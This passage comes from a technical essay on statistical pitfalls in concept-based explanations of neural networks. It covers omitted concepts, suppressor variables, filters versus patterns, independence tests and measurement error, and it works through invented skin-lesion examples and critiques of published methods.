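MCCE also came within 0.04 of an earlier method that, unlike MCCE, has to learn from pairs of original and rewritten reviews. Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from the missing concepts.

The omitted-variable formula contradicts this explanation, at least for the coefficients. Adding a variable to a regression changes a concept's coefficient by the new variable's coefficient times its slope on that concept. This slope is zero by construction for the pseudo-concepts. So if the fit uses least squares, as the paper's equation specifies, adding the pseudo-concepts leaves the recorded concepts' coefficients unchanged and removes none of their bias.

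In the invented example, suppose the auditor has recorded only the ruler and the hidden feature is a perfect measure of the border. The pseudo-concept is then B − 0.5R, and the regression gives

logit = 2R + 2(B − 0.5R)

The fit is now perfect, but the ruler's coefficient is still 2, because making the hidden feature uncorrelated with the ruler removed the part that could have corrected the bias. Adding the hidden feature itself would have given the correct value of 1.

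The lower errors probably come instead from how Gao and Chen predict the effect of a change. They subtract the network's *actual* output before the change from the fitted output after it, both with the pseudo-concepts and in the regression on recorded concepts only. Any lack of fit therefore becomes part of the predicted effect, and the pseudo-concepts reduce the lack of fit. The table shows this for erasing the ruler from the four of the original eight photographs that contain one, where the true change is always −2.

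| Number of photographs | Border | Actual logit | Predicted change, ruler only | Predicted change, with the pseudo-concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | irregular | 3 | −2 − 3 = −5 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| 1 | regular | −1 | −2 − (−1) = −1 | −5 − (−1) = −4 |

The average error falls from 2.5 with the ruler only to 2 with the pseudo-concept, but the coefficient is still twice as large as it should be.

This calculation keeps the pseudo-concept fixed while the ruler changes. If the auditor recalculated the pseudo-concept for the new ruler value, using the slope of 0.5 from the whole dataset, the predicted change would be −2, which is correct. That would be equivalent to regressing on the hidden feature itself. Gao and Chen's printed formula for a single review recalculates the pseudo-concepts, but from that review's concepts alone, so it's hard to know which calculation produced their results. With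 real hidden states, recalculating could also leave the concepts with almost no effect, as adjusting for a network's own activations does.

A simple check would be to subtract the fitted output before the change instead of the actual output. If the pseudo-concepts stay fixed, least-squares regressions with and without them must then predict identical effects. Gao and Chen don't report this comparison. They present the coefficients of the recorded concepts as a global explanation of the classifier, but the better predictions aren't evidence that those coefficients are unbiased. They also acknowledge that they tested the method on only one dataset.

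### Missing concepts in a bottleneck model

Omitting concepts also affects the weights of a bottleneck model. *Concept frustration* studies an outcome that depends linearly on known and unknown concepts, all normally distributed, and derives the most accurate classifier that uses only the known concepts. Its weights are the known concepts' own weights plus a second term, the omitted-variable formula in matrix form.

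The paper also derives the classifier's accuracy:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(variance of the weighted sum of known concepts / variance that the known concepts can't explain)

To apply this to the invented example, suppose B and R are normally distributed, a lesion counts as melanoma when 2B + R is above zero, and the model's only input is the ruler.

| Correlation of border and ruler | Ruler's weight | Accuracy |
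|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 77% |
| 0 | 1 | 65% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.8 | −0.6 | 65% |

The most accurate model in the table has twice the correct weight. The models in the second and fourth rows are equally accurate, but their weights have opposite signs. So high accuracy doesn't show that the weights are right, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show which way they are wrong.

The paper focuses mainly on unknown concepts that conflict with the relation between two known ones. For example, a traveller measures the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. Going underground shortens both distances, which makes no sense to somebody with no concept of depth. The researchers call depth a *frustrating* concept. They propose detecting such concepts by comparing the directions that a bottleneck model learns for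 its known concepts with directions that a second model finds without annotations, giving more weight to differences that affect the prediction.

In 600 simulated datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate when the unknown concepts conflicted with the known ones than when they reinforced them. Ordinary networks did about equally well in both cases, so the task hadn't become harder. The bottleneck models also estimated the known concepts less accurately when the unknown ones conflicted with them.

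The evidence from real data is more limited. One task was to detect sarcastic headlines from positive and negative sentiment, with sentiment intensity as the missing concept. The other was to tell gulls from terns. In both, the measured conflict between the two known concepts fell when the researchers added the missing one, with a p-value of 0.0488 over ten overlapping training sets. The researchers had chosen the known concepts because they conflicted, so these tests don't show how well the method would find a missing concept that nobody suspects.

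Even a reliable detector of conflict would miss many biased weights. Conflict requires at least two known concepts, but the ruler's weight is wrong in three of the four rows above even though the ruler is the only known concept. An unknown concept that reinforces the known ones also shifts their weights and makes the model more accurate.

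## Nonzero coefficients on unrelated concepts

The invented skin-lesion classifier has a logit of exactly 2B + R. When the ruler's correlation with the border is −0.5, its slope is zero in a regression on the ruler alone, but its coefficient is 1 in a regression on both concepts. A *suppressor* is a variable that is unrelated to the outcome on its own but gets a nonzero coefficient when other variables are included. Researchers disagree about whether such a variable should count as important in an explanation.

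### Subtracting the light from the redness

The usual example has two measurements, one containing a signal plus a disturbance and the other containing only the disturbance. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) use it to study explainable AI (XAI) methods in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. In a version with concepts, a hypothetical network estimates whether a lesion is inflamed (S = 1) or not (S = −1). Warm lighting (W = 1) makes everything in a photograph look redder and cool lighting (W = −1) does the opposite, so the measured redness is M = S + W. Inflamed lesions are no more likely than others to be under warm light.

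| Inflamed | Lighting | Measured redness M | M − W |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | warm | 2 | 1 |
| yes | cool | 0 | 1 |
| no | warm | 0 | −1 |
| no | cool | −2 | −1 |

Redness minus warm lighting, M − W, always predicts inflammation correctly. If the network's logit is M − W, a surrogate regression on both concepts gives redness a coefficient of 1 and warm lighting a coefficient of −1. A regression on warm lighting alone gives it a slope of zero.

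The two middle rows show why lighting helps predict inflammation. Both photographs have a redness of 0, and only the lighting shows which lesion is inflamed. Measured redness is a collider because inflammation and lighting both affect it. Holding redness fixed in a regression therefore creates an association between inflammation and lighting. Redness alone explains half the variance of inflammation and lighting alone explains none, but together they explain all of it.

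A suppressor's weight can be smaller than the other weight. In the more general version that Wilming and colleagues analyse, the second measurement may capture only part of the disturbance in the first. The second measurement's weight divided by the first's is minus the slope from predicting the first measurement's disturbance from the second measurement. If that disturbance and the second measurement are unrelated, the second measurement's weight is zero.

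Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrate + 40 if diabetic + noise

A glucose reading of 125 is typical both for a diabetic who ate nothing and for a healthy person who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. Among people with the same reading, those who ate a bigger breakfast are therefore less likely to be diabetic. An importance method that accounts for the glucose reading gives carbohydrates a negative score, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

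### When a joint regression reverses a sign

A suppressor is a borderline case of something more general. A concept can have a positive slope on its own and a negative coefficient in a joint regression, or the other way round. With two predictors, all variables scaled to variance 1, the joint coefficient of the predictor with the weaker correlation with the outcome is

b_weak = (r_weak − r_strong × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

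Here r_weak and r_strong are the two predictors' correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The denominator is positive, so the numerator determines the sign. If r_weak and r_strong have the same sign, the weaker predictor's coefficient reverses when

r₁₂ > r_weak / r_strong

For a suppressor, r_weak is zero, so any correlation with the stronger predictor gives it a nonzero coefficient.

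In the invented classifier with its usual correlation of 0.5, the single-concept slopes are 2 for the ruler and 2.5 for the border. Their ratio is 0.8, which is above the correlation, so the ruler's coefficient stays positive. If a different network computes 2B − 0.5R, the slopes are 0.5 and 1.75. Their ratio is 0.29, which is below the correlation, so the sign of the ruler's coefficient reverses. Photographs with rulers have higher logits on average, even though the ruler itself lowers this network's logit.

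Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, checked for such reversals in a study of whether models store common phrases like "pick up" as wholes. For each model they trained a probe, a classifier that detects "up" from the model's activations, and applied it to more than a thousand phrases. They then regressed the probe's logit on each phrase's frequency and on how predictable "up" is after the verb. A lower logit means that "up" looks less like the ordinary word. They trained some probes only on the separate word "up", and others also on words that contain it, such as "cup".

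The table shows five of the ten cases. OLMo and BabyLM are text models. Whisper transcribes speech, using an encoder to process the sound and a decoder to produce the text.

| Model and probe | Correlation of logit with frequency | Correlation of logit with predictability | Ratio, weaker to stronger | Correlation of the two predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, separate word | −0.34 | −0.54 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
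| BabyLM (smallest), also inside words | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Whisper decoder, separate word | −0.08 | −0.19 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Whisper decoder, also inside words | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Whisper encoder, also inside words | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.46 | 0.31 |

Only the fourth row meets the condition. Frequency had a coefficient of −0.09 on its own and 0.05 when predictability was included. Both 95% intervals included zero, so even this reversal is uncertain. The variance inflation factor was only 1.10, but a low value doesn't rule out a reversal, because the factor depends on how the predictors correlate with each other and not on how they correlate with the outcome.

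Houghton and colleagues also flag both encoder cases, because a negative ratio is below any positive correlation. But the condition doesn't apply when the correlations with the outcome have opposite signs. The formula then makes the coefficient larger without changing its sign. After comparing the separate and joint regressions, Houghton and colleagues also conclude that neither encoder case is suppression. In the decoder case, they believe the joint regression masks a real negative effect of frequency. They consider and reject the explanation that frequent phrases got lower logits only because such phrases tend to be predictable, but a difference between two uncertain coefficients is weak evidence either way.

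### Important for the diagnosis or for the network?

Haufe and colleagues argued in 2014 that the weights of linear models are easy to misread because they can highlight suppressors. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) build on this objection in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They define importance so that a feature can be important only if it is statistically dependent on the *target*, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

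They give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, while the disease itself is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who saw the weight on sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. By their definition, neither sex nor warm lighting is important, but many standard methods score such features as important. In the two-variable case, Wilming and colleagues prove that a suppressor gets a nonzero score both from the model's gradient and from shuffling each feature's values and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

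The other view is that the network does respond to the lighting, so the weight of −1 is correct. The 2023 paper with the disease marker acknowledges this kind of importance, calling it influence on the model's decision, and notes that most current methods are designed to measure it. Janzing and colleagues likewise treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of how those inputs relate to the target.

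Both views are correct here because they address different questions. Dependence on the target measures whether a concept alone is informative about inflammation, while the weight describes how the network combines its concepts. The distinction between total and direct effects reconciles them. Switching on a warm lamp raises both W and the measured redness by 2, and because the network subtracts the lighting, the logit doesn't change. The total effect of lighting is therefore zero, but its direct effect, with the measured redness held fixed, is −1 per unit.

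An auditor who leaves suppressors such as the lighting concept out of the explanation can miss a real weakness. Suppose the clinic buys a camera that corrects the colours itself, so that M = S. The network still subtracts W, so its logit becomes S − W. An inflamed lesion under warm light now gets a logit of 0, the same as a healthy one under cool light.

An auditor who relies on weights alone can misunderstand what the network is doing. The network uses lighting to correct redness, so removing that concept would make it less accurate, even though the weight on lighting looks like a shortcut. Removing sex from the disease model could be worse, because healthy patients of the sex with the higher normal level would more often appear to be ill.

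A concept can be unrelated to the target but still related to the prediction. For example, a network that subtracts too much and computes M − 2W has a logit of S − W, even with the old camera. Lighting still has nothing to do with inflammation, but warm light now lowers the logit. If "unrelated" were defined relative to the target, lighting would count as unimportant to this network, which is hard to defend in an audit. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use the model's output instead of the true label, so that they explain the model rather than the task.

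Martin and Haufe acknowledge that looking at each variable separately also misses variables that are informative only in combination. If two independent variables are each 1 or −1 and the outcome is their product, neither is informative alone, but together they determine the outcome. Their proposed solution still considers variables together, but when it assesses one variable, it treats the others as if somebody had set them. In the diabetes example, setting the glucose reading breaks its link with the disease, so carbohydrates get no importance. The method requires a causal graph, and its importance formula uses the true outcome rather than a network's output, so it doesn't show whether a given network responds to carbohydrates.

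In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added watermarks to photographs of cats and dogs and found that heatmaps mostly follow what stands out in an image. Neither side of this dispute would be happy with such heatmaps.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy for linear models is to reverse the regression. The weights that recover a signal from several measurements form a *filter*, and part of their job is to cancel disturbances. What the signal leaves in each measurement is a *pattern*. For a model with output w·x, where x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights, the conversion is

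a = Cov(x)·w / Var(w·x)

Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Multiplying it by w gives the covariance of each input with the output, so each entry of a is the slope from regressing that input on the output.

In the redness example, M has variance 2, W has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The filter is (1, −1).

- For redness, the covariance with the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1.
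- For lighting, it is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

The output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), and the suppressor has disappeared.

For the invented skin-lesion classifier, the same conversion turns the weights 2 and 1 into 2.5 and 2, each divided by the logit's variance of 7. Apart from that common factor, these are the single-concept slopes. The entries are always proportional to those slopes when the concepts have equal variances, so the pattern of a surrogate regression has the same problem as a regression that leaves out the other concepts. The ruler's entry is 80% of the border's, although its weight in the formula is only half as large. If the correlation were −0.5, the ruler's entry would be zero, and an auditor would miss a shortcut that changes the logit.

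Gjølbye and colleagues extend the conversion to nonlinear models. They fit a linear surrogate around one input, then regress the nearby inputs on the surrogate's output. In their simplest example, the class depends on the product of two signals, s₁ and s₂. The model receives s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, where d is a disturbance. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the local weights are proportional to 1, 2 and 1, so the disturbance gets as much weight as the first input. The conversion reduces the disturbance's weight to zero.

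Their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, though. In a very small neighbourhood that extends equally far in every direction, the inputs are almost uncorrelated, so the conversion would hardly change the weights. The method therefore needs a fairly wide neighbourhood to remove suppressors, which makes the explanation less local.

### Which direction is the concept?

The difference between filters and patterns matters most for concept activation vectors. The usual vector is a filter, because it consists of the weights of a classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. It points in the direction that best separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. TCAV tests how the output responds to a small step in that direction, but the test requires the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears, which can be quite different.

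Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply Haufe's idea by regressing each activation on the concept:

activation's entry in the vector = Cov(activation, concept) / Var(concept)

For a concept that is present or absent, this vector has the same direction as the difference between the average activations with and without it.

Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ = S + W and a₂ = W, where S represents the concept of inflammation. The filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The pattern is the right direction because an inflamed lesion raises a₁ without changing a₂. The table shows how much the logits of four invented networks would rise per unit step in each direction.

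| Logit | Rise along the filter | Rise along the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ | −1 | 0 |
| a₁ + a₂ | 0 | 1 |
| a₁ − a₂ | 2 | 1 |

The network in the second row responds only to lighting, but with the filter it appears to respond negatively to inflammation. The network in the third row responds to inflammation, but with the filter it appears not to.

Pahde and colleagues tested pattern vectors and filter vectors on artificial birds whose class depended on a single body part. A network has to use that part, so its TCAV score should be far from the neutral value of 0.5. The scores were as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks with pattern vectors, but for only one network with filter vectors.

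They also used the vectors to remove shortcuts. They put timestamps on some melanoma photographs, trained networks on them, then penalized the networks for responding in the timestamp's direction. When every test image had a timestamp, one network's accuracy rose from 54% to at most 60% with a filter and to 73% with the pattern vector. But the pattern vector also lowered its accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, a larger drop than with any filter. For real band-aids in the photographs, the network was equally accurate with both kinds of vector.

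Patterns can also be wrong when concepts are correlated, a case Pahde and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose the two activations are the border B and the ruler R from the invented classifier, which have a correlation of 0.5. The filter for the ruler is (0, 1), because the second activation already equals the concept. The pattern is (0.5, 1), because photographs with rulers also have more irregular borders. The logit 2B + R rises by 1 along the filter, which is the effect of adding a ruler, and by 2 along the pattern, which is the ruler's single-concept slope.

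Haufe's general formula handles this case if the analyst has recorded both concepts:

A = Cov(x)·W·Cov(ŝ)⁻¹

Here W has one filter per column, ŝ lists the concept estimates that the filters produce, and A has one pattern per column. The last factor adjusts for the correlations among the concepts, so the ruler's pattern becomes (0, 1). This factor can't adjust for concepts that nobody recorded.

Filters are still better for deciding whether a concept is present, and Pahde and colleagues recommend them for post-hoc bottleneck models. The last layer of such a model can use an accurate concept score even if the filter doesn't point in the direction the concept moves the activations.

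### Testing for independence instead

A correlation or a coefficient can be zero while the prediction still depends on the concept. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, define importance by statistical dependence on the network's prediction, of any form, and distinguish three versions. The first two concern a whole population of inputs and the last a single input:

- A concept and the prediction are *marginally independent* if knowing the concept reveals nothing about the prediction.
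- They are *conditionally independent* if knowing the concept reveals nothing further once the other concepts are known.
- They are *locally conditionally independent* if, once some of the input's other concepts are fixed at their observed values, fixing this concept too doesn't change the distribution of the network's possible outputs.

In their example, a stick in a photograph may be informative about whether a network predicts "dog", but not once we know the photograph shows a tail and paws. In the redness example, warm lighting is instead marginally independent of the prediction M − W, but dependent on it given the measured redness. Much of the dispute over suppressors is about whether marginal or conditional independence should count.

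If the prediction is an exact linear function of the concepts and no concept is redundant, a joint coefficient of zero means conditional independence. Otherwise, neither a zero nor a nonzero coefficient settles the matter. Three invented cases illustrate this:

| Network and photographs | Coefficients | Actual dependence |
|---|---|---|
| logit = B × R, with B and R independent and each 1 or −1 | 0 for both in a joint regression | together the two concepts determine the logit |
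| logit = 2B + R, with correlation −0.5 | 0 for the ruler on its own | with a ruler the logit is 3 or −1, without one it is 1 or −3 |
| logit = B², with B graded 0, 1 or 2 and a ruler (R = 1) only next to grade 2 | 1 for the border and 2 for the ruler | the network ignores the ruler |

In the last row, B + 2R gives logits of 0, 1 and 4, which fits the network perfectly. The ruler gets a nonzero coefficient only because the equation has no term for the curvature. The coefficient misrepresents the network, and this is not a case of suppression.

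Teneggi and Sulam test independence by betting against it. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each new observation changes it:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + fraction bet × payoff)

Both the fraction and the payoff lie between −1 and 1. The payoff averages zero if the concept and the prediction are independent, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The test rejects independence when wealth reaches 1/α. With α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, and the probability of ever reaching it is at most 5% if the two are independent.

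To test marginal independence, the procedure takes two inputs and swaps their concept values. If the concept is unrelated to the prediction, the swapped pairs of concept value and prediction look like the real ones. A function learned from earlier inputs scores both kinds of pairs, and the bettor wins when the real pairs score higher. To test conditional independence, the procedure instead replaces the concept's value with a random one that is plausible given the other concepts. The local test generates random activations that match some of the input's concepts, and checks whether the outputs change when the activations must also match the tested concept.

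Concepts can also be ranked by how quickly the test rejects. If the bettor always stakes half their wealth, a steady payoff of 0.5 multiplies that wealth by 1.25 each round, so it reaches 20 after 14 rounds. With a payoff of 0.1, it takes 62 rounds. But the number of rounds doesn't measure effect size in logits or show whether the concept raises or lowers the prediction.

The result depends on which relations the scoring function can detect and on the amount of data. In one simulation, a conditional test with a linear function never rejected independence, however strong the dependence was, while one with a more flexible function detected it. When Teneggi and Sulam tested a network that counts coloured digits, 100 images weren't enough to rank the digits correctly.

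They also compared their tests with the weights of post-hoc bottleneck models on photographs of animals, using eight vision-language models, which process both images and text. For each species they tested 20 attributes, half of which the species has. On average, the marginal test scored 0.65 at picking out the right attributes, the conditional test 0.57 and the bottleneck weights 0.53, where 1 is perfect. These differences are small compared with the variation between cases. An attribute counts as right if the species has it, which doesn't prove that the network uses it.

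The conditional test also needs a good model of how the concepts vary together. Teneggi and Sulam had to estimate that model from data for real images, and if the replacement values it produces are unrealistic, the test can reject independence for a concept that adds nothing. Even a correct rejection shows dependence only given the other recorded concepts, so a network that responds to an unannotated blue tint accompanying rulers can still seem to depend on the rulers.

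## Concepts measured with error

A concept can be in the regression and still be badly measured. Annotators disagree about which borders are irregular, and models that score concepts make mistakes. Suppose the auditor of the invented skin-lesion classifier, whose logit is exactly 2B + R, has recorded every ruler correctly but has only a noisy measurement of the border:

B* = B + U

The noise U has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to the border and the ruler. The network still responds to the real border in the photograph, so only the auditor's record is noisy.

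Least squares needs just the variances and covariances:

- The variance of the border measurement is 1 + 1 = 2, instead of 1.
- Its covariance with the ruler is still 0.5, because the noise is unrelated to the ruler.
- Its covariance with the logit is still 2.5, for the same reason, and the ruler's is still 2.

The two equations for the joint coefficients therefore change in one place, the first number:

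2·b_B + 0.5·b_R = 2.5

0.5·b_B + b_R = 2

The second equation gives b_R = 2 − 0.5·b_B. Substituting this into the first gives 1.75·b_B = 1.5, so b_B = 0.86 and b_R = 1.57. The ruler now has nearly twice the border's coefficient, even though the network weights the border twice as heavily as the ruler.

The border's coefficient shrinks by a factor that Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, give in general form:

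factor = V / (V + noise variance)

V is the part of the concept's variance that the other concepts in the regression don't predict. Here it is 0.75, so the factor is 0.75/1.75 = 0.43. If the border were the only concept in the regression, V would be 1 and the factor would be 0.5. Adding correlated concepts increases the shrinkage because they predict some of the concept's variance but none of the measurement noise.

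The ruler's coefficient rises because the border is measured with error, so the regression only partly controls for it. The border's coefficient falls by 2 − 0.86 = 1.14, and the slope of the border on the ruler is 0.5, so the ruler's coefficient rises by 1.14 × 0.5 = 0.57. This is the omitted-variable formula, applied to the part of the border's contribution that the measurement misses. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) calls the same effect contamination bias, in a regression where noise in a test score shifts part of its coefficient to socio-economic status.

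| Noise variance in the border | Border's coefficient | Ruler's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1.84 |
| unlimited | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the measurement is worthless and the ruler gets its single-concept slope.

Errors in yes-or-no annotations have a similar effect. If annotators get a random 10% of the borders wrong, an error rate many auditors would be happy with, both coefficients are 1.43. With any more errors, the ruler's coefficient is larger.

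These regressions still describe the recorded data correctly. As *Causal Dantzig* (2017) points out, the shrunken coefficient is the right one for predicting the outcome from the noisy measurement. It is wrong only as a description of how the network responds to the border itself.

### Easy concepts gain at the expense of hard ones

Many people remember measurement error as something that only shrinks coefficients towards zero, which would make it a fairly harmless problem. *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) describes this as a common mistake. Error in one concept can bias the coefficients of all the others and even reverse their signs, as *MEBoost* (2017) notes. The same noise in the border does this to three invented networks:

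| Network's logit | Ruler's coefficient, border measured exactly | Ruler's coefficient, noisy border |
|---|---|---|
| 2B + R | 1 | 1.57 |
| 2B | 0 | 0.57 |
| 2B − 0.5R | −0.5 | 0.07 |

The network in the second row does not use rulers, but an auditor with 400 photographs would report that it uses them as a shortcut, because the ruler's coefficient would be about eight standard errors from zero. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found this problem in simulations of psychological research. When researchers controlled for an unreliably measured variable, false positive rates were highest in large samples with moderate reliability, sometimes approaching 100%.

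The distortion depends on how noisy the concepts are relative to each other. If the noise of variance 1 is in the ruler instead, the classifier 2B + R gets coefficients of 2.29 for the border and 0.43 for the ruler, so the shortcut looks minor. If both concepts have this much noise, the coefficients are 1.07 and 0.73, which are in the right order. A chart of concept weights therefore exaggerates the relative importance of concepts that are easy to recognize. A ruler has straight edges and printed numbers, while the irregularity of a border is a matter of judgement, so an auditor is likely to overestimate the network's reliance on rulers. If the shortcut were a faint blue tint, which is harder to recognize, the auditor would be likely to underestimate the network's reliance on it.

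*Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* responds to a suggestion that more noise doesn't always mean more bias. The paper derives the relation between noise and bias without assuming that both variables are equally reliable, and attributes cases where more noise doesn't bring more bias to an artefact. Network 2B shows how such cases can arise. If only the border is noisy, the ruler's false coefficient keeps rising with the noise. If both concepts have the same amount of noise, the coefficient rises to 0.27 at a noise variance of 1 and falls to 0.16 at a variance of 4, because the ruler's own noise eventually shrinks it.

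So far we have assumed that the noise is independent of everything else, which is optimistic when a model produces the scores. Many concept explanations use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), CLIP's score for one concept also reflects correlated concepts, and a concept that is absent but suggested by the scene can score about as high as one that is present. Suppose the border score is B + 0.5R, because a ruler suggests a suspicious lesion. Twice this score is exactly 2B + R, so the regression gives the border a coefficient of 2 and the ruler a coefficient of 0, which hides the shortcut that independent noise in the border exaggerated.

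### U-ACE and the penalty on uncertain concepts

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, try to take the errors into account. Their method, U-ACE, estimates an error for each concept score and then penalizes weights on concepts with large errors. It needs no human annotations:

1. CLIP compares each image with the concept's name. The similarity is cos θ.
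2. The method looks for a direction in the network's last layer that reproduces these similarities across the audit dataset. The quality of the match is cos α, where 1 is perfect.
3. The concept's score for the image is cos θ × cos α, and its error is sin θ × sin α.
4. A regression of the network's logits on the scores gives the weights.

The regression uses the formula

w = (XᵀX + k·D)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the concept scores and y the logits. D is a diagonal matrix with each concept's squared average error, and the method chooses k from the data. This is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each concept. If the last layer matches one concept with cos α = 0.95 and another with cos α = 0.5, the second gets a penalty nearly eight times as heavy, given the same similarities to the images.

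Piratla and colleagues first tested U-ACE on networks that distinguish cars from planes, with a letter pasted into the corner of each image. All the methods tested detected how strongly the letter was correlated with each class in the training data. They then added up to 50 irrelevant animal names to the list of concepts. U-ACE still ranked the relevant concepts highly, while two methods based on post-hoc bottleneck models got steadily worse.

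In another test, a network separated red and green images from blue and white ones, but the only concepts available were "red or blue", "green or blue", "blue or red" and "blue or green". One of the bottleneck methods gave these concepts weights of −75.4, 21.9, −1.4 and −23.1. U-ACE gave each a weight of 0.1 or less. With equal numbers of each colour, a linear regression on perfect annotations would also give zeros, although the first two concepts together identify the colour exactly.

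The most realistic test used 730 concepts and the scene datasets ADE20k and Pascal. The researchers ranked the concepts for 50 scenes and compared the rankings with those from a lasso on human annotations. They measured the average difference in rank on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Human annotations | TCAV | Two bottleneck methods | U-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from human annotations, ADE20k | – | 0.13 | 0.19 and 0.16 | 0.09 |
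| Difference from human annotations, Pascal | – | 0.41 | 0.20 and 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Difference between the two datasets | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.32 and 0.33 | 0.19 |

U-ACE was also the best at finding known shortcuts in an object classifier. It ranked the shortcut among the top 10 of 2,020 concepts for 25 of 40 classes, compared with 14 and 22 classes for the bottleneck methods.

U-ACE is evidently more stable, but it doesn't correct the bias from measurement error. Noise of variance 1 in the border changed the first number in the equations from 1 to 2. A correction has to subtract the noise variance from that number, but U-ACE adds a penalty to it. With a penalty equal to the noise variance, the number becomes 3 and the coefficients are 0.55 and 1.73, which are further from the correct 2 and 1 than without the penalty. U-ACE also varied less between datasets than even the explanations from human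 annotations did (last row of the table), which fits this reading because a method can reduce variation by shrinking uncertain weights.

The estimated error also measures how well the network's last layer reproduces CLIP's scores, so a concept that CLIP consistently scores incorrectly can still get a small error. Piratla and colleagues leave to future work the uncertainty about what CLIP has learned.

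A linear regression is easy to correct if the auditor knows the noise variance. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) recommends *regression calibration*, which replaces each noisy value with a prediction of the true one. In the invented example, the best prediction of the border is 0.43B* + 0.29R, and a regression on this prediction and the ruler gives coefficients of 2 and 1. The correction makes the coefficients vary more from sample to sample, whereas U-ACE makes them vary less but adds bias.

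### A second measurement as an instrument

Auditors rarely know the noise variance, but a second measurement of the same concept can make up for this. Suppose another annotator rates the borders, also with noise of variance 1, and the two annotators' errors are unrelated. The covariance between their ratings is then 1, the variance of the true border, because only the true border is common to both. Using this covariance in place of the first rating's variance of 2 gives

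1·b_B + 0.5·b_R = 2.5

0.5·b_B + b_R = 2

and the solution is 2 and 1 again.

The second rating is an *instrumental variable*, or instrument. According to Jerzak and Jessee, an instrument must be correlated with the true concept, unrelated to the error in the first measurement, and unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. They also warn that analysts often rescale noisy scores to variance 1, which makes the method overcorrect. Dividing the first rating by its standard deviation of √2 would raise the border's coefficient from 2 to 2√2, or about 2.83.

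Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, obtain the two measurements by splitting the data from which a model constructs a variable. They reanalysed a study of German parliamentary speeches in which language associated with women drew fewer reactions, and the estimated effect grew by 50–100% for most outcomes. The method needs no human annotations, but the errors of the two measurements must be unrelated, which is doubtful for concept scores. According to *Biases in estimates of air pollution impacts* (2023), errors are likely to be correlated whenever models use the same inputs. For example, two scoring models that look at the same photograph may both mistake a shadow for an irregular border. Canen and Enamorado's main assumption also treats the model's average output as the true value, so their method removes random variation in the scores but not consistent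 mistakes.

### The label as an instrument

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, use the true label as the instrument. They worry about context, such as green light reflected from leaves, which changes how a bird looks and can also mislead the person annotating its colour. Their causal graph has these arrows:

- from the label to the true concepts, because the species determines a bird's features;
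- from the true concepts to the image;
- from the context to the image and to the recorded concepts;
- from the label directly to the image, for features that are not on the list of concepts.

The recorded concept is the true one plus a contribution from the context:

c = d + h(u)

Here c is the annotation, d the true concept and u the context. If the context is independent of the label, h(u) has the same average in every class, so differences between the classes' average annotations come only from the true concepts.

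The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the average annotation of each concept for each label.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the images.
3. Train a second part to predict the label from the predicted concepts, allowing for the uncertainty in them.
4. For each image, subtract every concept's average over the dataset from its predicted value, and rank the concepts by the result.

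To motivate its debiasing method, one study compared predicting the annotations of 312 bird concepts from the image with predicting them from the species alone. It used the original annotations, which differ between birds of the same species, unlike the simplified ones that Koh and colleagues used. The image predicted 112 of the concepts better than the species did. The ten concepts with the largest advantage were all colours of the back or upper tail, which the surroundings can easily affect. One annotator marked a pelagic cormorant as definitely having a green back, although the average for its species was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The debiased model predicted 0.11.

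Bahadori and Heckerman interpret the 112 concepts as a sign of noise or of a shared context. But real differences between birds of the same species, such as different colours in males and females, would also make the image a better predictor of an annotation than the species is.

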